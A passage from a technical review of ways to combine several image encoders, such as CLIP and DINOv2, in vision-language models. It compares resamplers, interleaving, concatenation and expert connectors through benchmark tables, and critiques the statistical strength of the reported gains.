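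*BRAVE* (Kar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2024) combines five encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. A linear layer brings each encoder's tokens to a width of 1,408, and the model then joins them into one sequence of 1,223 tokens. A 12-layer module called a resampler reads this sequence with 160 queries of width 768, or 32 per encoder, which reduces the amount of data by a factor of 14. Every query has access to every token from all five encoders. At 32 queries per encoder, the two encoders in the running example would need 64 queries, and the language model would receive 64 image tokens instead of 512.

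The resampler also receives the user's question, so the information it extracts can depend on that question. In BRAVE, removing the question lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.8% to 81.4% on VQAv2, a broad test of questions about photographs, and from 65.7% to 64.9% on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge.

In the Spatial Vision Aggregator, which Tong and colleagues built for Cambrian-1, the queries form an $L \times L$ grid over the image, and each query attends only to the tokens from its own region in every encoder. If encoder $k$ produces a grid of $m_k L \times m_k L$ tokens, each query attends to $m_k^2$ of them, and to $\sum_k m_k^2$ tokens across all encoders.

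In the running example, a 16 × 16 grid of queries gives $m_k = 1$ for both encoders. Each query then averages just two tokens, $c_i$ and $d_i$:

$$z_i = w_C\,V_C c_i + w_D\,V_D d_i, \qquad w_C + w_D = 1$$

The attention in Cambrian-1 resembles additive mixing, but each encoder has its own learned matrix and the mixing weights vary from patch to patch. With an 8 × 8 grid, each query averages four tokens from each encoder, and the language model receives 64 tokens. Cambrian-1 also inserts the same kind of attention between layers of the language model, so that the model can use the uncompressed features again while it processes the question.

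| Operation | What enters the connector | Image tokens in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 256 × 1,024 | 256 |
| Additive mixing | 256 × 1,024 | 256 |
| Channel concatenation | 256 × 2,048 | 256 |
| Interleaving or appending | 256 × 1,024, twice | 512 |
| Resampler, 64 queries | 256 × 1,024, twice | 64 |
| Spatial Vision Aggregator, 16 × 16 queries | 256 × 1,024, twice | 256 |
| Spatial Vision Aggregator, 8 × 8 queries | 256 × 1,024, twice | 64 |

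Every image token in the last column has width 4,096.

Tong and colleagues compared their aggregator with channel concatenation and with a resampler that lacked the spatial restriction, using the same four encoders for all three. On tests of reading text and charts, concatenation scored 50.1, the resampler 27.1 and the aggregator 55.5. On vision-centric benchmarks, which depend more on close looking than on knowledge or reading, the scores were 52.6, 42.6 and 53.2. The aggregator therefore beat concatenation by 5.4 points on reading but by only 0.6 on the vision-centric benchmarks, which test for the kind of perception failure that motivated adding DINOv2.

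The resampler's poor result may be partly due to too little training data, since it has to learn from scratch which parts of the image belong to which query. Kar and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million image-caption pairs, while Cambrian-1's experiments used 1.2 million examples to train the connector. When Kar and colleagues switched to a dataset about 30 times smaller, VQAv2 accuracy fell from 79.6% to 76.9%. That drop is modest, so the missing spatial restriction probably matters too.

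### Encoders that do not fit together

Both encoders in the running example produce a 16 × 16 grid, but grid sizes can differ. In Cambrian-1, CLIP takes images of 336 pixels and produces 24 × 24 tokens, while DINOv2 takes images of 518 pixels and produces 37 × 37. Additive mixing and channel concatenation need one token from each encoder at every position, so Tong and colleagues interpolated all the grids to 576 tokens for their concatenation experiments. Interpolation computes each new token from its nearest neighbours in the old grid. Reducing DINOv2's 1,369 tokens to 576 blurs fine detail, which weakens the local features DINOv2 was chosen for. The aggregator reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it needs grids whose sides are multiples of $L$. Since 37 is prime, DINOv2's grid still has to be resized unless $L$ is 1 or 37.

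Pixel unshuffling shrinks a grid by stacking each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring tokens into one token four times as wide, so 32 × 32 tokens of width 1,024 become 16 × 16 tokens of width 4,096. Unlike averaging, this keeps every value, but it requires a larger connector. Appending one encoder's tokens to the other's works with any number of tokens from each.

A difference in scale between the features is harder to notice. If CLIP's tokens were ten times as long as DINOv2's, additive mixing with $\alpha = 0.25$ would give DINOv2 three quarters of the weight, but CLIP's part of the sum would still be more than three times as long. With channel concatenation, the connector can compensate by making $W_D$ larger, but DINOv2's features start out with little influence on the output, and a change in $W_D$ has a tenth of the effect of a change of the same size in $W_C$. Rescaling both sets of tokens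 to the same typical length before joining them would avoid this.

Because DINOv2's features also start with no connection to language, CLIP's tokens become useful earlier in training, and the model can come to rely on them. Kar and colleagues guarded against this by hiding each encoder's features at random 20% of the time during pre-training, which forced the resampler to use the others. Without this step, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.3% on VQAv2 but rose from 65.7% to 66.0% on OKVQA, so either reliance on a single encoder was not a serious problem in their model or these tests don't detect it. Additive mixing lacks this protection because one connector translates both encoders' features with the same weights. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the model followed instructions less well as DINOv2's share rose.

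### A direct comparison

Most developers choose a fusion operation along with new encoders, new data and a new language model, which makes it hard to tell what the operation contributes. Azadani, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Mixture of Vision Encoders Paradigm for Enhanced Visual Understanding*, tried to isolate its effect. They used the language model InternLM2-7B and cut each image into as many as six tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus a thumbnail of the whole image. Each encoder supplied 256 tokens per tile. To interleave them, they alternated the encoders' tokens within each tile before moving on to the next tile.

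Each pair of encoders combined SigLIP or InternViT, both strongly aligned with language, with DINOv2, the segmentation model SAM or the convolutional network ConvNeXt. In the cross-attention variant, one encoder's tokens were the queries that attended to the other's tokens. The scores below are averages over eight general benchmarks.

| Encoders | Appending | Interleaving | Channel concatenation | Cross-attention |
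|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternViT + SAM | 64.3 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| InternViT + ConvNeXt | 63.7 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| InternViT + DINOv2 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| SigLIP + SAM | 64.2 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt | 63.5 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 62.5 |

Interleaving came first in five of the six encoder pairs and tied with appending in the other. Its lead over channel concatenation was largest in the pairs with DINOv2, at 3.0 and 2.5 points, and was 0.2 to 0.9 points in the rest. Azadani and colleagues suggest that interleaving preserves spatial relationships and integrates the two sources better. This would explain its lead over appending, which uses the same tokens in a different order. Its lead over channel concatenation could also come from having twice as many tokens.

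The extra tokens from interleaving slowed the model less than the count of operations might suggest. With InternViT and SAM, it generated 42.5 tokens per second after channel concatenation and 40.3 after interleaving, about 5% fewer. The language model processes the image once but does further work for every word of the answer, so a longer image sequence adds little to the time for a long reply. The language model's context length is a tighter limit than speed. Six tiles and a thumbnail take up 3,584 tokens with interleaving and 1,792 with concatenation, and Azadani and colleagues give context length as one reason for stopping at six tiles.

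All the scores in the table come from models in which both encoders share one connector. In a further experiment, Azadani and colleagues kept interleaving but gave each encoder its own connector, which tests the effect of sharing connector weights. They describe it as a test of whether to merge before or after adaptation to the language model, but this type of connector processes each token independently, so the order makes no difference with interleaving.

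When InternViT was paired with a second encoder, separate connectors raised the average score from 64.9 to 67.5 with SAM, from 64.5 to 66.8 with SigLIP, from 63.1 to 65.3 with CLIP, and from 63.7 to 65.6 with ConvNeXt. With DINOv2 the average rose only from 66.7 to 67.0, and the score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.8 to 74.3. Azadani and colleagues think separate connectors help by preserving what is specific to each encoder. If so, the pairing with DINOv2 should have gained a lot, not the least, because DINOv2's features have no prior connection to language and InternViT's do.

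The final model, LEO, combines InternViT and SAM with tiling, interleaving and separate connectors, and averaged 67.5. Replacing interleaving with appending lowered the average to 66.5, and replacing it with channel concatenation lowered it to 66.1. LEO does not contain DINOv2, so these figures are only indirect evidence about a CLIP-DINOv2 model. The earlier comparison of SigLIP with DINOv2 is much closer to that case because it pairs a contrastive encoder with a self-supervised one.

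Even there, the evidence is limited. Azadani and colleagues do not estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs, and differences of half a point could easily be chance. None of the eight benchmarks is vision-centric, so a higher average does not mean the model distinguishes more CLIP-blind pairs. The single-encoder baseline is also doubtful. They list 60.8 for InternViT alone, but its eight scores are identical to those they list elsewhere for InternVL, an earlier model. If they reused InternVL's scores, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding SAM.

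In BRAVE, Kar and colleagues compared a resampler shared by five encoders with five separate resamplers, each pre-trained with its own encoder. The shared resampler scored higher on VQAv2 (79.6% against 78.5%), although the separate ones had five times as many trainable parameters. A resampler has to discard most of its input, and a shared one can use the features from all the encoders to select what to keep. LEO's connectors pass on every token, so they don't need to make this selection.

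### Choosing a connector for each token

In all these designs except the attention-based ones, every token from an encoder goes through the same connector. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoCHA*, let the path vary. They combined CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, and built each encoder's connector from four small two-layer networks, called experts. For each token $e$, a linear layer called a router scores the four experts. The two with the highest scores process the token, and the connector adds up their outputs:

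$$h = \sum_{k \in \text{top 2}} g_k(e)\,\text{MLP}_k(e)$$

The weights $g_k$ add up to 1. The router selects among experts within one encoder's connector, so it cannot skip an encoder or give DINOv2 more weight than CLIP. All four encoders run on every image, and the model appends all their tokens. In the running example, two encoders would still give the language model 512 tokens. At the connector width assumed earlier, the eight experts would have about 168 million parameters, a quarter of them active for any one token.

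A second module lets the encoders' tokens influence one another before they reach the language model. It finds the three most similar tokens from the same encoder and the seven most similar from the others, and combines them into an aggregate $a$. A gate then blends this with the original token $x$, number by number:

$$x' = (1-g)\,x + g\,a, \qquad g = \sigma\big(10\,(a - x - 0.2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate has no learned weights and is asymmetric. If $a$ exceeds $x$ by 0.5, $g$ is about 0.95 and the aggregate almost replaces the original, but if $a$ is 0.5 below $x$, $g$ is about 0.001 and the original stays. The module therefore roughly takes the larger of the two numbers, which is a strange rule for features whose sign and size carry meaning.

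Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs. With all four encoders, replacing ordinary connectors with experts raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.4%, and adding the second module raised it to 65.2%. The experts lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.8% with SigLIP alone, and from 60.8% to 57.8% with SigLIP and ConvNeXt. CLIP and DINOv2 were not tested as a pair, so it is unclear whether routing would help when only those two are combined.

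Pang and colleagues also compared appending with channel concatenation, using the four encoders and the expert connectors. Appending scored higher on all five benchmarks, including 68.0% to 61.0% on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and 89.0% to 87.1% on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. They suggest that an encoder with large feature values, such as CLIP, may dominate the others when they share a token. They did not test this by measuring the sizes of the features or repeating the comparison after rescaling them.

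## The first mixing experiments with CLIP and DINOv2

Tong, Liu and colleagues tried additive mixing and interleaving in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the paper that introduced MMVP. If CLIP drops details that DINOv2 keeps, a language model that receives both sets of features should get more MMVP pairs right. Every mixture they trained scored higher than CLIP alone, but the largest gains came in an early model that scored far below random guessing. With DINOv2 added, its better-trained successor got five more of the 150 pairs right at one resolution and ten more at another.

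### Two recipes and two tests

The experiments used the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, each with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model and the ViT-L/14 version of both encoders. In the first training stage, the mixed models learned from 595,000 captioned images. In the second, the LLaVA models made three passes through 158,000 instruction examples, and the LLaVA-1.5 models made one pass through 665,000.

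The two sets of instruction examples differ in kind as well as in size. For the smaller set, GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises about photographs. *Visual Instruction Tuning* explains that this version of GPT-4 accepted only text, so it worked from captions and lists of object positions instead of the photographs themselves. If the captions and lists did not mention which way a dog was facing, the answers used to train LLaVA were unlikely to mention it either. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) created the larger set by adding public collections of questions about images, many with answers of a single word or phrase.

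Tong, Liu and colleagues measured visual accuracy with MMVP and the ability to follow instructions with LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 questions about 30 photographs. A text-only GPT-4 answers each question from a written description of the photograph. It then rates its own answer and the tested model's from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The benchmark score is the tested model's rating as a percentage of GPT-4's.

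### Additive mixing

Tong, Liu and colleagues tested additive mixing only on the original LLaVA, with 224-pixel images. They first trained five models, with DINOv2 shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and then added shares of 0.625 and 0.875 to check the trend.

| DINOv2 share | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CLIP alone) | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
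| 0.75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 1 (DINOv2 alone) | 13.4 | 68.5 |

They concluded that DINOv2 features improve the model's vision but weaken its ability to follow instructions. The decline on LLaVA-Bench is almost certainly real, because the score falls each time the DINOv2 share increases. If the share made no difference, seven scores would appear in that order only once in 5,040 times. The individual drops are less reliable. On a companion benchmark, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), three runs of one model gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the first drop in the table is only 2.4 points.

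Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 lowered the score by 13.3 points in all. Training LLaVA on the conversations alone, without the descriptions and reasoning exercises, lowered its score by 11.3 points, and skipping the instruction stage lowered it by 63.6. The model with DINOv2 alone had therefore learned to answer questions about images reasonably well, even though its encoder was trained without captions.

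Much of the decline in "instruction following" could also come from errors in naming things, even if the model follows instructions as well as before. GPT-4's ratings take accuracy into account, so a model that answers in the right form but calls a sheep a goat loses points. The connector had only 595,000 captions to learn which words go with DINOv2's features, and in the mixtures it had to translate CLIP's features as well.

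On MMVP, the rise from 5.5 to 18.7 is large, but the location of the peak is uncertain because the scores at shares of 0.75 and 0.875 differ by only about three pairs. Five of the seven scores (5.5, 7.9, 13.4, 15.0 and 16.5) do not correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 150. Tong, Liu and colleagues do not explain this, but rounding to the nearest whole pair would not change the pattern.

### Interleaving

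Additive mixing improved results on one benchmark at the expense of the other, so Tong, Liu and colleagues instead tested interleaving on both versions of LLaVA.

| Model | Pixels | Image tokens | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP alone | 224 | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA, CLIP alone | 336 | 576 | 6.0 | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA, interleaved | 224 | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 | 51.0 |
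| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP alone | 336 | 576 | 24.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 224 | 512 | 28.0 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 336 | 1,152 | 31.3 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

On the original LLaVA, interleaving scored two points lower on MMVP than the best additive mixture but seven points higher on LLaVA-Bench. The web page for *Eyes Wide Shut?* summarises the result as a 10.7% increase on MMVP "without compromising the model's ability to follow instructions". The increase is in percentage points and compares the interleaved model at 224 pixels with CLIP alone at 336. It would be 11.2 points against CLIP alone at 224 pixels. The 336-pixel baseline is the better choice because it uses 576 image tokens, slightly more than the interleaved model's 512, so a longer image sequence cannot explain the gain.

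On LLaVA-1.5, interleaving lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 2.0 points at 224 pixels and 2.9 at 336. These drops are close to the 3.2 points that the original LLaVA lost with an equal additive mixture. LLaVA-Bench has only 90 questions, so drops of this size could be noise, but scores also fell on four of the five other benchmarks in the paper's appendix.

| Benchmark | CLIP alone, 336 pixels | Interleaved, 224 pixels | Interleaved, 336 pixels |
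|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 61.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 |
| MMBench (broad multiple choice) | 67.7 | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| VQAv2 (short answers about photographs) | 80.0 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| MM-Vet (open-ended answers) | 35.4 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Tong, Liu and colleagues describe the interleaved model's performance on MMBench as similar to the original's, although it scored 6.1 points lower at 224 pixels and 2.3 lower at 336. Some of the loss at 224 pixels probably comes from the lower resolution, which makes small print harder to read. At 336 pixels, both models use the same resolution, but the interleaved model still scored 2.6 points lower on TextVQA. That loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because LLaVA models are normally tested on 5,000 TextVQA questions, and with that many the difference between two models' scores has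 a standard error of about one point.

Interleaving improved the score on POPE, the test for invented objects, by 0.8 points at 336 pixels. Liu and colleagues gained about half as much with CLIP alone, using a version of LLaVA-1.5 that cuts a 448-pixel image into tiles and encodes each tile separately. This version averages 86.3 over POPE's three sets of questions, compared with 85.9 for the standard model. It also gained 1.2 points on TextVQA and 1.1 on MMBench, the benchmarks on which interleaving lost most. If a developer can accommodate a longer image sequence, adding CLIP tokens may be better than adding DINOv2 tokens, at least for tasks like these.

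### Scores below the level of guessing

Random guessing gives 25% on MMVP, and every additive mixture scored less than that. So did the interleaved version of the original LLaVA.

To see what such scores can mean, let $s$ be the share of pairs for which a model gives different answers to the two photographs, and let $c$ be the share of those that it has the right way round. Then

$$\text{MMVP score} = s\,c$$

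A model with no useful information about the relevant detail has $c = 1/2$. Its score can still rise from 5.5 to 18.7 if $s$ rises from 11% to 37%, that is, if its two answers differ more often. The MMVP score does not distinguish this model from one that is always right when its answers differ and whose $s$ rises from 5.5% to 18.7%.

Liu and colleagues report that the original LLaVA usually answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions because its instruction data contained few of them. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", for which the correct answer is "yes" exactly half the time. In that paper's tests, LLaVA answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on how the researchers chose the absent objects. That explains why LLaVA with CLIP alone scored 50.0 and 50.1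 on POPE. The interleaved model's 51.0 is still about what a model would get by always answering "yes".

Many MMVP questions also have "yes" and "no" as their options, such as whether a truck's door is open. A model that answers "yes" for both photographs gets no point, even if its encoder captured the difference. Adding DINOv2 could raise the score without supplying the relevant detail. MMVP includes only pairs of photographs whose DINOv2 features differ, so adding DINOv2 tokens makes the language model's two inputs less alike. Its two answers would then probably differ more often, whether or not the reason was relevant to the question.

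A score below 25% does not prove that a model is guessing. The earlier count of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers showed that the model, which scored 25.3%, was nearly always right when its two answers differed. The same count for the additive mixtures would show whether they were guessing, but Tong, Liu and colleagues published only the share of pairs with two right answers. Their results on the original LLaVA show that DINOv2 changed how the model answers, but not how much more visual detail it could detect.

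### The effect of better training

The largest improvement in these experiments came from replacing the original LLaVA with LLaVA-1.5, without adding a second encoder. With CLIP alone at 336 pixels, the original LLaVA scored 6.0 on MMVP and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7, a difference of 28 pairs. The best additive mixture gained about 20 pairs and interleaving gained 16 on the original LLaVA. The two LLaVA models received the same CLIP features, but LLaVA-1.5 had a two-layer connector, a newer version of Vicuna and the larger set of instruction examples.

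The instruction examples probably mattered most. Liu and colleagues added the changes to a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA one at a time and tested it on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Adding the VQAv2 question set to the training data raised the score from 809.6 to 1,197.0. Telling the model during training when to answer with a single word or phrase raised it to 1,323.8, and the two-layer connector added only about 31 more points. They did not test on MMVP, but its questions also call for short answers.

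LLaVA-1.5's score of 24.7 is no better than chance. But if the 13-billion-parameter model resembles the smaller one, it rarely swaps the two answers in a pair, so most of its 37 correct pairs reflect real differences it detected. The original LLaVA missed most of those pairs with the same encoder output, so at least those failures were not caused by details missing from CLIP.

Better training also made the second encoder less useful. In both versions of LLaVA, Tong, Liu and colleagues compared CLIP alone at 336 pixels with the interleaved model at 224. The interleaved model got 16 more pairs right with the original LLaVA and 5 more with LLaVA-1.5. One explanation is that DINOv2 helped the original model partly by correcting its tendency to answer "yes", which short-answer training had already corrected in LLaVA-1.5. Another is that DINOv2 and better training helped with many of the same pairs.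 With only 150 pairs, the difference between the two gains could also be partly due to chance.

### Five pairs out of 150

The gain from 24.7 to 28.0 on LLaVA-1.5 is the most informative single result, because the baseline was no longer stuck on one answer and the interleaved model used fewer image tokens. In pairs, it is an increase from 37 to 42. If MMVP's 150 pairs are a random sample of all the pairs the researchers might have chosen, the standard error of a score $p$ is

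$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{150}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. The baseline's standard error is 3.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 5.1 points, so the gain of 3.3 is well within the range of chance. At 336 pixels the gain is 6.7 points with a standard error of 5.2, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

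Both models answered the same questions, so a more sensitive test is possible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference between the models' scores on each question, which cancels out the variation caused by some questions being harder for both models. For MMVP, only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong matter. If the models are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either model.

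At 224 pixels, the result would favour interleaving most if it kept all 37 pairs the baseline got right and added five. If gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, which is still above the usual 5% threshold. If interleaving instead gained 15 pairs and lost 10, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 42% of the time. The ten-pair gain at 336 pixels would pass the threshold if the interleaved model lost no more than five of the pairs the baseline got right, but two separately trained models could easily differ by more than that.

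Tong, Liu and colleagues did not report how many pairs changed in each direction. They released the code for *Eyes Wide Shut?* and the weights of an interleaved LLaVA-1.5, so others can count these pairs. Others can also switch off one encoder at a time to see what the model loses. The released code relies on a person or GPT-4 to mark the answers, which adds a little more uncertainty when the result depends on five pairs.

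Some of the results on the original LLaVA are much firmer. The rise from 5.5 to 18.7 under additive mixing is about 3.6 times its standard error. It remains significant after correcting for 18.7 being the best of six mixtures, although the doubts about what scores below 25% mean still apply. The exact ranking of the mixtures is less certain. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing every pair of models creates a multiple comparisons problem. Seven DINOv2 shares give 21 pairs of models, so about one comparison would look significant at the 5% level even if all seven were equally good.

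These calculations also leave out variation between training runs. Two models trained the same way from different random starting points will not give identical answers, and the published results include no repeated runs to show how much they would differ. Such omissions are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars and that many test sets are too small for the effects claimed. A benchmark would need about 2,700 pairs to detect a true difference between 24.7% and 28.0% four times out of five if the two models' results were independent, and fewer if the models were compared question by question.

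### Whether the gain comes from DINOv2

Even if the improvement on LLaVA-1.5 is real, it may not come from DINOv2's features, because the interleaved model at 336 pixels also has a second connector and uses 1,152 image tokens instead of the baseline's 576. Tong, Liu and colleagues argue that more tokens do not help by themselves, since going from 256 to 576 tokens raised the original LLaVA's score only from 5.5 to 6.0. But that model gave the same answer to nearly every pair, so it could hardly have shown a benefit from extra tokens. They did not run the corresponding test on LLaVA-1.5. At 224 pixels the number of tokens is not a problem, but the gain is only five pairs.

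The baseline may also have been trained differently. Its scores on VQAv2, TextVQA, POPE, MMBench, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) are identical to those listed in LLaVA's documentation for the released 13-billion-parameter model, which suggests that Tong, Liu and colleagues used that model rather than training their own. Liu and colleagues trained the released model on 558,000 captioned images in the first stage, while the interleaved models used the older set of 595,000. This difference probably has only a small effect, but the gain is also small, so the difference might explain it. It could also account for part of the losses on other benchmarks.

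Tong, Liu and colleagues then replaced DINOv2 with two other self-supervised encoders, MAE and MoCo v3, still at 224 pixels and with 512 tokens. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, and MoCo v3 learns by matching altered versions of the same image while separating different images.

| Second encoder | MMVP | Correct pairs | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP alone, 336 pixels) | 24.7 | 37 | 85.9 |
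| MoCo v3 | 26.7 | 40 | 86.1 |
| MAE | 27.3 | 41 | 86.1 |
| DINOv2 | 28.0 | 42 | 86.3 |

DINOv2 beat MAE by one pair and MoCo v3 by two, although MMVP's selection rule favours DINOv2 over both. DINOv2's lead would probably have been larger if the model had been using information specific to its features of those photographs.

The three similar results could mean that any encoder trained without captions supplies details that CLIP lacks. They could equally mean that a second connector, a second set of tokens or a fresh training run is enough to produce the gain. Interleaving CLIP with another caption-trained encoder, such as SigLIP, using the same data and number of tokens, would help to separate these explanations. If that model also gained four or five pairs, the improvement would not depend on training the second encoder on images alone.

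## Later training comparisons with one encoder and several

Since 2024, several groups have trained vision-language models that differ mainly in their image encoders. Adding DINOv2 to a contrastive encoder clearly improved only the models' ability to find a described object in a picture. Counting improved a little, scores on depth and spatial relations rose in some comparisons and fell in others, and reading printed text often got worse. When Tong and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP in a three-encoder model, its average score on vision-centric benchmarks barely changed. They did not test whether the model could draw a box around an object, so it is still unclear whether adding CLIP instead of DINOv2 would improve object-finding as much.

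### The training runs

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) started from LLaVA-1.5 and changed one design choice at a time, keeping the random starting weights and the order of training examples the same. It joined DINOv2 to CLIP or SigLIP by channel concatenation, so the second encoder added no image tokens. It skipped the stage that trains only the connector, because this saved 20 to 25% of the computation without lowering scores.

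Tong and colleagues kept that stage for Cambrian-1 and concatenated up to four encoders. *Fusion to Enhance* (She and Wu, 2025) added DINOv2 to CLIP, using much smaller language models. *CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined DINOv3 with SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, and compared the result with Molmo, an existing open model.

| Study | Encoders compared | Language model | Training examples | Image tokens |
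|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karamcheti and colleagues | CLIP or SigLIP, with and without DINOv2 | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 665,000 | 576 with CLIP, 729 with SigLIP |
| Tong and colleagues | Combinations of SigLIP, CLIP, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 | Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 1.2 million, then 737,000 | 576 |
| She and Wu | CLIP, with and without DINOv2 | TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B | 558,000, then 665,000 | Doubled by interleaving, unchanged by their own method |
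| Deria and colleagues | SigLIP2 with DINOv3, against Molmo | Qwen2 7B | PixMo and RefCOCO collections | DINOv3 adds none |

None of these studies matched the total encoder size of the single-encoder and fused models. DINOv2 ViT-L has about 307 million parameters and the SigLIP model about 400 million, so fusion nearly doubles the number of vision parameters. Karamcheti and colleagues describe their fused models as having "virtually no added parameters", which is true only of the connector. A contrastive encoder with 700 million parameters would be a fairer comparison for the pair than SigLIP alone.

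### Locating objects

RefCOCO consists of photographs and short descriptions of objects in them, such as "guy in white shirt". The model has to write the coordinates of a box around the right object. Its answer counts as correct if the predicted box $P$ and the true box $T$ overlap enough:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)} \ge 0.5$$

RefCOCO+ describes objects only by appearance, and RefCOCOg uses longer descriptions. OCID-Ref shows cluttered scenes recorded for robotics and uses a lower threshold of 0.25. The table gives Karamcheti and colleagues' scores for the two contrastive encoders with and without DINOv2, grouped by type of task.

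| Benchmark | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (location) | 65.3 | 71.1 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| RefCOCO+ (location) | 58.8 | 64.8 | 55.8 | 67.3 |
| RefCOCOg (location) | 59.9 | 65.3 | 56.8 | 67.9 |
| OCID-Ref (location in clutter) | 44.2 | 47.7 | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
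| POPE (invented objects) | 87.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| GQA (reasoning about photographs) | 63.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| VizWiz (general, some unanswerable) | 56.0 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| TextVQA (reading) | 49.7 | 15.7 | 54.9 | 52.2 |

Adding DINOv2 improved all eight localization scores, by 3.5 to 6.0 points with CLIP and by 11.0 to 12.5 with SigLIP. SigLIP gained more partly because it locates objects less well than CLIP does. On RefCOCO, the best fused model beat the best single encoder by 8.6 points, which is a better measure of the benefit of fusion than the 12.5-point gain over SigLIP.

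The improvement also held up when Karamcheti and colleagues changed the language model, its size and the amount of training. These are the RefCOCO scores:

| Language model and training | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, one pass | 65.3 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama-2 7B, one pass | 66.4 | 64.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, more data, two passes | 72.0 | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2 13B, one pass | 70.9 | 59.2 | 76.6 |
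| Llama-2 13B, more data, two passes | 73.4 | 69.7 | 79.4 |

Fusion beats the better single encoder every time, by 5.7 to 8.6 points. Five separate training runs of the fused model are much stronger evidence than the single runs behind the MMVP results in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

Longer training also helps a lot. With CLIP alone and padded images, a second pass through the data raised RefCOCO accuracy from 64.1 to 71.2. Adding DINOv2 to the same model raised it to 72.4 with only one pass, and replacing Vicuna with the language model Mistral raised it to 71.1. RefCOCO accuracy evidently depends partly on how well the language model has learned to write coordinates, which improves with longer training. But fusion still added 5.8 points to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model after two passes and with more data, so DINOv2 does more than speed up this learning.

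DINOv2 does badly at the task by itself. With 224-pixel images, the model scored 28.7 on RefCOCO with DINOv2 alone and 59.9 with CLIP alone. Karamcheti and colleagues think that the contrastive encoder supplies meaning and DINOv2 supplies low-level spatial detail. That fits the scores, because a model has to identify the "guy in white shirt" before it can place the box. After a short training run, DINOv2's features would be of little use for matching a description to an object, but could still help to find the object's edges once CLIP or SigLIP had identified it. The experiments do not separate these two steps. Counting how often each model boxes the wrong object, and how often it boxes the right one inaccurately, would do so.

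Karamcheti and colleagues report that DINOv2 and SigLIP together give significant gains "across the board" (p = 0.0016), while the gain with CLIP is not significant (p = 0.37). To put the benchmarks on a common scale, they subtract the mean score over all their models and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They then test whether the differences between paired models tend to be positive. Four of the twelve benchmarks measure localization, so success at that one skill counts four times. The test also doesn't measure how much a score would change if they retrained the same model from another random start. TextVQA scores fell in both comparisons, so the gains were not "across the board".

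### Counting, spatial relations and depth

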